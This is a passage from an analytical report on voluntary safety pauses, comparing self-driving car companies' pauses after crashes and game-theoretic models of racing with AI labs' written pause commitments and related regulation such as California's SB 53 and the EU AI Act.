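There is little sign that pausing restored public trust. About as many people were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2019 as in April 2018, although Uber had spent nine months off the road and returned very cautiously. Most of the public may never have noticed how Uber returned. Fear might also have grown if Uber had carried on as before, especially if it had had another crash.

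By the time of Cruise's crash in October 2023, members of the public could buy driverless rides, so their behaviour after it is a better guide to trust than their stated fears. Over the next two years they bought far more rides from Waymo, the industry's largest surviving company, so any damage to the industry's reputation did not stop Waymo from growing.

### Test miles in California

Companies with testing permits report their autonomous miles to the California DMV each year, for the 12 months from 1 December to 30 November. The reports are a poor record of what Uber lost, because it did most of its testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania. Even before the crash, Waymo and Cruise drove nearly 76% of the autonomous miles in California, according to The Robot Report, and Uber and all the other companies drove the rest.

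The reports do show that the rest of the industry kept expanding after the Tempe crash. VentureBeat reported that companies drove about 2.88 million miles in the 2019 reporting year, over 800,000 more than the year before. Uber had no California permit during that time.

Cruise had much more to lose in California. It passed Waymo in test miles in 2020, and in the 2023 reporting year it drove more than 2 million miles without a safety driver, nearly double Waymo's total, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*. It drove another 580,000 or so with one. Cruise therefore led in driverless testing when its permits were suspended, and the industry's total fell by half in the next reporting year:

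| Reporting year | With a safety driver | Driverless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.7 million | About 3.4 million | 9,068,861 |
| 2024 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 | 4,498,066 |
| 2025 | Not broken down here | Not broken down here | More than 9 million |

The 2023 total comes from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and Insurance Journal (2024) is the source for the miles with a safety driver. The later figures are from the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) and the California DMV (2026).

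Cruise's absence can explain only part of this drop. If Cruise drove no test miles in California in the 2024 reporting year, its absence would account for about 2.6 million of the 4.6 million lost miles. Some of the rest may be due to Waymo's growth. The totals cover only testing permits, so a company's test miles fall when it moves cars from driverless testing to paid service, even though it is driving more. By 2025, the industry's test miles had fully recovered without Cruise.

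### Did Waymo take Cruise's customers?

Waymo provided fewer than 1 million rides in 2023 and 4 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, and 15 million in 2025, according to Hong. Its weekly figures show how quickly it grew after Cruise stopped:

| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| 2023 (average) | Under 20,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
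| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

Some of Cruise's riders in San Francisco almost certainly switched to Waymo, the other company with permission to charge for driverless rides across the city. But Waymo was slow to fill the gap. In May 2024, seven months after Cruise left, Waymo had 250 cars in San Francisco. It did not open its service to all residents until June, according to Silicon UK's *Waymo Doubles Weekly Paid Robotaxi Trips Since May*. By September 2026 it had more than 1,200 cars in the area, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026).

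Waymo took even longer to start service in Houston, another of Cruise's cities. It began offering rides there in February 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, more than two years after Cruise paused. Much of Waymo's other growth came from places such as Los Angeles, Atlanta and Miami, where Cruise was not running its driverless service at the time of the crash. Waymo's rides also grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, a period when Cruise had no paying customers for Waymo to take.

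Money and patience explain more of this growth. Pedro Pacheco, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Meyer that Waymo benefited from mostly staying out of trouble, expanding steadily and having wealthy investors. As a sister company of Google, it could afford to grow cautiously. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion to enter more cities, and by October it was operating in 15. GM, by contrast, cut Cruise's budget three months after the pause began.

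Waymo may still have gained from Cruise's absence in ways that ride counts don't measure. It did not have to match Cruise's fares in San Francisco, and being the clear leader may have made it easier to hire engineers and raise money. GM then cited growing competition as a reason to quit, so Waymo's progress during the pause hurt Cruise, even if few of Waymo's new riders had ever used Cruise.

### The price of Waymo's freeway pause

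Waymo's freeway pause in 2026 allows a cleaner estimate, because it followed no reported injury and California did not suspend the rest of the service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to follow the company's rides in California before, during and after it:

| Period in 2026 | Rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| April (peak) | 330,400 |
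| June | About 315,000 |
| July and August | About 288,000 |
| September | About 357,000 |

The pause in public freeway rides lasted from late May to late July. If Waymo's California ridership had stayed at April's level throughout June, July and August, it would have provided about 440,000 more rides, so it lost roughly a tenth of its rides in the state over the summer. By September, ridership there was 8% above its April peak.

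This rough estimate may be too high or too low. Waymo might have kept growing without the pause, in which case it lost more. But its growth in California had already slowed before the pause, and summer demand may have been weak anyway. The average trip also grew from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third, although freeway rides were available for only part of that time. If losing freeway access had mainly reduced longer trips, the average should have stayed short until access returned. Hubbard suggested airport trips and a larger service area as other possible reasons for the increase.

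Waymo also kept adding cars while it had fewer riders. The share of its California miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in the third quarter. Waymo may have been using some of those cars to prepare for new areas, but if the pause left others idle, the pause cost Waymo more than the lost fares.

The data do not show where the missing riders went. They may have taken a rival's car, driven themselves or stayed at home, so even this pause does not prove that a competitor gained. The pause does suggest that a market leader can suspend part of its service for about two months and win its riders back soon afterwards.

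Cruise was in a much weaker position. It had stopped everywhere, its owner was cutting its budget, and its main rival, Waymo, had plenty of money to expand. Cruise clearly lost ground during its absence, but the DMV had already barred its driverless cars from San Francisco before it decided to stop elsewhere. That decision probably widened the gap with Waymo. We can't measure by how much, because no company has kept its driverless cars running in other states after dragging a pedestrian and losing its largest market.

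## Theory: when a firm gains by stopping, and when its promise is believed

Waymo soon won back the riders it lost during its freeway pause, but Cruise never returned to paid service. A firm deciding whether to pause can't know which outcome it will get. It has to weigh what it would lose by stopping against the harm it might avoid. Economists have models of most parts of that choice.

### A simple rule for one firm

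Suppose a firm has just had an incident and is legally free to carry on. A pause pays if

C + R < (p − q)·s·L + f·F

The table defines the symbols and gives each an illustrative value, with money in millions of dollars. None of the values is an estimate for a real company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Direct cost of the pause, such as lost fares and idle staff | 100 |
| R | Ground lost to rivals because of the pause | 0 or 80 |
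| p | Chance of a second incident without the pause | 0.10 |
| q | Chance of a second incident with the pause | 0.04 |
| L | Total harm from a second incident | 1,000 |
| s | Share of that harm the firm bears | 0.5 |
| f | Chance of a forced suspension that the pause would avert | 0.3 |
| F | Cost to the firm of a forced suspension | 400 |

The pause saves the firm 0.06 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 30 in expected harm and 0.3 × 400 = 120 in expected suspension costs, or 150 in all. If rivals gain nothing, the pause costs 100 and the firm stops. If the firm would also lose 80 to rivals, the pause costs 180 and the firm keeps going. If the chance of a forced suspension is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the pause saves only 50, and the firm keeps going even if rivals gain nothing.

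Most of the benefit in this example comes from the regulator. Making the firm pay for all the harm it causes would add only 30, so without the threat of suspension the firm still wouldn't stop. The firm gains by pausing only if the chance of suspension exceeds 17.5% when R is 0, or 37.5% when R is 80.

A strong threat can also cause pauses that aren't worthwhile for society. In this example, the pause prevents 60 of total expected harm at a direct cost of 100. The safety benefit alone would justify the pause if a second incident did 2,000 of harm. But as the possible harm grows, the firm's share of it tends to shrink, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. A firm worth $5 billion would bear at most 5% of a $100 billion disaster.

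The rule counts only suspensions that the pause would prevent. Arizona suspended Uber's testing a week after Uber had paused it, so the pause did not prevent that suspension. Firms can also misjudge the threat of suspension, as Cruise did when it was still hoping to expand the day before California suspended its permits.

### Stopping before the law does

Firms can restrain themselves to prevent new laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, consumers can push for a law, but organizing takes time and money. Firms can therefore clean up just enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile. If a law would be worth $100 million to the public and would cost $30 million to campaign for, voluntary improvements worth slightly more than $70 million to the public should be enough to prevent it.

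Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also studied releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat increased.

The same reasoning suggests that a firm will pause only for as long, and only in as many places, as it needs to keep regulators away. It is likely to concede more to an agency that can already suspend its permit than to a public that would first have to win a new law.

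*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes discouraged voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. An industry-wide pause might likewise hold off regulation better than one firm's pause, whether or not it fixed the danger.

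### When each firm waits for the other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models why coordination is hard.

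The decision rule shows part of the problem. Take two identical firms with the values above, and suppose that a firm that pauses alone loses 80 and its rival gains all of it. The table gives one firm's profit or loss compared with neither firm pausing:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pauses | +50 | −30 |
| Firm continues | +80 | 0 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather pause together than both continue, but each would do even better by continuing while the other paused. They therefore need some way to enforce a joint pause.

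The problem is easier if the firm that continues gains less than 50, perhaps because the other firm's customers stay at home. Then each firm wants to pause if it expects the other to, and they mainly need to trust each other. Waymo was slow to fill the gap Cruise left in San Francisco, so a rival's immediate gain may be well below the pausing firm's loss.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that favour cooperation between AI developers. Four of them correspond to entries in the table:

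- *Shared upside* is a large gain when everyone cooperates (+50).
- *Shared downside* is a poor result when nobody does (0).
- *Low exposure* is a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone (−30).
- *Low advantage* is a small gain from exploiting a firm that does (+80).

The fifth, *high trust*, is confidence that the others will cooperate. Askell and her colleagues think that developers may underestimate how much their interests overlap, and that correcting such mistakes would help. That would be enough if the firms only needed trust, but not if a firm correctly believed it could gain 80 by cheating.

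### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

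A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The *enmity*, e, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2 to show the chance of disaster:

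| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, enmity between teams makes a race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. More surprisingly, so does information about where the teams stand. A leader that sees a rival close behind has good reason to cut corners on safety, while a team without this information can't tell whether taking extra risk would change the result. But each team chooses its safety level only once, so the model can't show how a firm would respond to a rival's pause.

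*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when the market exceeds a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts spending towards speed. Commitment devices, which bind a firm to its promise, improve outcomes in some circumstances.

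### One lab's pause and everyone's pause

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much one lab's restraint could achieve. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes their AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

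| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% each | 75% |
| One lab slows down | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% each | 6% |

One lab's near-total pause therefore reduces risk only 27% as much as a common rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat, but if the prize were smaller, they could speed up in response to modest restraint.

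The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tried 25%, and a common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%. In the main version, competition for the prize explains most of the labs' reluctance to slow down. This is partly because Gan made competition strong enough for racing labs to spend half their computing power on capability research, so the result isn't independent evidence that rivalry matters this much.

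A pause may set a leading lab back less than it fears. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that if the lab keeps installing chips during a pause, the end of development is delayed by less than the length of the pause. With the growth rates in Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month project would delay its completion by only about five months. But rivals install chips too, so installing chips during the pause does more to shorten the lab's own delay than to reduce the ground it loses to them.

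A follower may also take longer to catch up than its lag suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country six months behind the leader that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

Companies that are behind may be the least willing to match a pause. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants weren't running AI companies, but the result suggests that a leader shouldn't expect a rival that is behind to pause too.

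### When restraint can last without a regulator

Firms may restrain themselves without a law if the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances more slowly than the firms could at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

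If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium (where neither firm can gain by changing course alone), and the firms can keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In one numerical example in this middle range, both firms would prefer to slow down together. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The leader therefore races, even though the difference is only about 1.5%.

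Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months. If that firm secretly races while its rival develops only as fast as safety research, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. In the middle range of risk, with a ceiling on how dangerous development can become, firms won't hold back if they can hide their progress for too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

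Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because the firms in their model can respond to what they learn. A firm may take more risks if it knows a rival is close behind, but fewer if it knows the rival would quickly notice cheating.

Better monitoring doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Very slow detection can leave both firms racing until disaster. But with faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. So when trust is moderate, better monitoring can make an early stop impossible to sustain, until further improvement makes it possible again.

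Some of these models also apply to countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) covers when self-interest would lead two states to pause. It considers the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of a superintelligent AI, and uncertainty about the technology.

Even a pause that suits both countries may become harder to maintain. In Gan's model of international agreements, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In one example, the agreement remains workable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These durations depend on assumed costs and payoffs, but the example shows why a pause that works at first may need stronger monitoring later.

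### Why a promise to pause may fail

A firm gives up little when it promises to pause. Suppose a firm in the earlier example promises to pause after any serious incident, while it has no close rival. It expects to gain 50 by keeping its promise. By the time an incident happens, a rival has caught up, R has risen to 80, and the firm would lose 30 by keeping its promise. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the firm no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes.

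The firm will keep its promise only if it expects to lose more than 30 by breaking it. If outsiders would notice a broken promise only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 120. A promise is therefore more believable when the penalty for breaking it is large, outsiders can see whether the firm has kept it, and someone outside the firm can impose the penalty. The firm could agree in advance to forfeit money if it breaks the promise, or give an outsider the power to stop its work.

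A pause already under way can also reveal what the firm believes, but only if a firm that saw no danger would find the pause too expensive. With a 30% chance of forced suspension, a pause that costs 100 saves the firm 120, even if the firm thinks pausing does nothing for safety. Its decision to stop is then weak evidence of danger. If the chance of suspension is 5% and rivals gain nothing, pausing is worthwhile only if the firm believes it cuts the chance of a second incident by more than 16 percentage points.

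By this test, Uber's long pause in Pennsylvania is better evidence of concern than Cruise's stop outside California or Nvidia's pause, which cost Nvidia very little.

### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful test of voluntary promises without penalties. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created it in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for cutting pollution, members assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled no member for falling short.

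In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical firms, using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. The records covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

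Members tended to be dirtier than other firms in their sectors, and they didn't improve faster after joining. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly relative to their sectors, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. After 1990, the annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 points for members.

The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is weak. The gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the study didn't measure whether they had fewer accidents. But none of the comparisons showed that the programme sped up members' progress.

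One likely reason is that members could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Dirtier firms had the most to gain. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that failed self-regulation often hurts the whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. A promise to pause could attract firms for the same reasons if nobody checked whether they kept it.

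The nuclear power industry's programme had stronger enforcement. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice shared its assessment of a member with the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In an earlier study, Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The industry also had fewer firms and less competition, so the threat of punishment may not explain all of the institute's success.

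King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge each firm. The chemical industry later moved partway towards this. By October 2002 it had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

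## What AI labs have promised in writing about pausing

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to Responsible Care is the *safety framework*, a lab's published rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had since followed. The chemical industry's codes set no targets, but some of these frameworks specify a level of danger at which the lab would stop building its model.

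To judge such a promise, outsiders need to know what triggers the pause, who decides whether to stop, who checks that decision, and which clauses allow the lab not to pause.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally relied on a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that Anthropic had to have ready before its models became dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic wrote that if the safeguards were not ready in time, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On paper, this was better than anything the car companies offered when they first paused, because Anthropic had published in advance both what would trigger a pause and what would end it.

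The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. In October 2024 Anthropic made this exception much broader. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, which could happen in a close race without any emergency. Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate if that happened.

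Anthropic also relaxed some requirements as they came closer to applying. In 2024 it extended the maximum time between comprehensive tests from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next safety level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it applied that level's safeguards to a model for the first time.

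Anthropic's reasons for the two changes were that testing every three months had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. These reasons may be good, but a company that can revise a standard a week before it applies will rarely have to break its promise.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment but kept the company's existing safeguards. Stronger measures that Anthropic had promised to take on its own, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

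Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund add another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

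Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage to a careless rival. That is more honest than waiting until then and breaking the promise, but it also shows how little stopped Anthropic from withdrawing it.

The July version still commits Anthropic to delay development or deployment in some situations:

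| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
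| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic has thus promised to pause when it would lose little ground by doing so, either because nobody is close behind or because its rivals are being careful too. It has promised much less for a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this only states an intention, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

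The threshold is also very high. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If models normally became 9 times better in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times better to meet this condition.

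In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but a bottleneck elsewhere keeps overall progress steady. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Outsiders would find it even harder to judge whether it has been met, since they can't see most of the evidence.

### Who decides and who checks at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose directors, must approve it too.

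Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if it covers a highly capable model and so much has been removed from the public version that readers can't properly assess it. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and are free to criticize it in public, but they can't stop anything. A separate annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

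*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that since the autumn, outside evaluators including METR have also worked inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. This should make it harder for Anthropic to hide a broken promise, though Anthropic still decides whether to pause.

The easiest way for Anthropic to avoid a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy is to change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. It revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months, although it described some of the changes as clarifications.

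### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

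Karnofsky is right about the text, but people rely on what a company's staff tell them as well as its footnotes. Anthropic benefited from the stronger reading for more than two years.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but later supported most of it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came to pause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also liked the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worried that other labs would weaken their own promises without becoming more open, and that Anthropic was still largely "grading its own homework".

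Dropping the promise doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business much. By June the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). If the main penalty for dropping the promise was a loss of trust, it was far too small to deter a company of that size.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

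OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a more direct promise to stop. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI wants to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In self-improvement, one test for Critical is whether AI research has run five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

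OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this condition is weak, because OpenAI could resume as soon as it had written the standard down. California's rule for reinstating a suspended testing permit has a similar gap. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a written standard without working safeguards shouldn't be enough.

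OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses a model and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group has to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes a partial pause more likely than a complete one. OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

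It is also unclear how strong the internal checks are. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards better than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 escape clause, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But they still tie OpenAI's standard to a careless competitor's, so if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be better and still be inadequate.

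OpenAI had to apply the Critical rules in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which is narrower than "halt further development" suggests. OpenAI could reply that it had specified stricter controls at the same time and that work meeting them could continue.

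In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August, 11 days after its warning about Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said the existing framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September it concluded that Astra was indeed Critical (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). As of early December there was no sign that it had published the new framework, so it was still judging Astra, its most dangerous model, under the old one.

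### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Seoul commitments

Other labs have made weaker or more conditional promises. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, listed pausing development as one possible response if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the lab added that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later and drew far more criticism, presumably because it had seemed to promise more.

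In its February 2025 framework, Meta clearly promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold and couldn't be made safer. But a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model that merely matched a dangerous one already available elsewhere would presumably not count, so the definition itself contained an exception to the promise.

xAI's August 2025 framework provided for temporarily shutting down a system if running it would unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. This resembles taking cars off the road after a crash. It deals with systems already in use and does not commit xAI to stop training a more dangerous one.

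All five labs had made a simpler promise in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. The commitment makes no exception for cases where a rival keeps developing, so Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with it. But each company sets its own thresholds and could take its rivals into account when setting them. Nobody can enforce the agreement.

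### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and regularly submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

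A lab can therefore now break the law by ignoring its published framework. But the lab writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't require labs to promise to pause, and no California agency can use it to suspend a training run the way the DMV suspends a driving permit. The maximum fine for one violation is less than the $1.5 million Cruise paid NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and would mean very little to a company worth $1 trillion.

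Anthropic covers SB 53 compliance in separate documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law. A lab can keep its legally binding framework modest and put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary one. But SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks.

The European Union comes closer to requiring a pause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

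Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can challenge their judgment. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers were due to start in August 2026. The Commission could use them to limit sales in Europe, but a lab could probably keep training an unreleased model in the United States.

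### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published its fullest explanation of when it would pause, *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It concerns the possibility that AI systems will design and train their own successors. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. If AI took over the rest of the research, small faults in one model could grow as it built the next.

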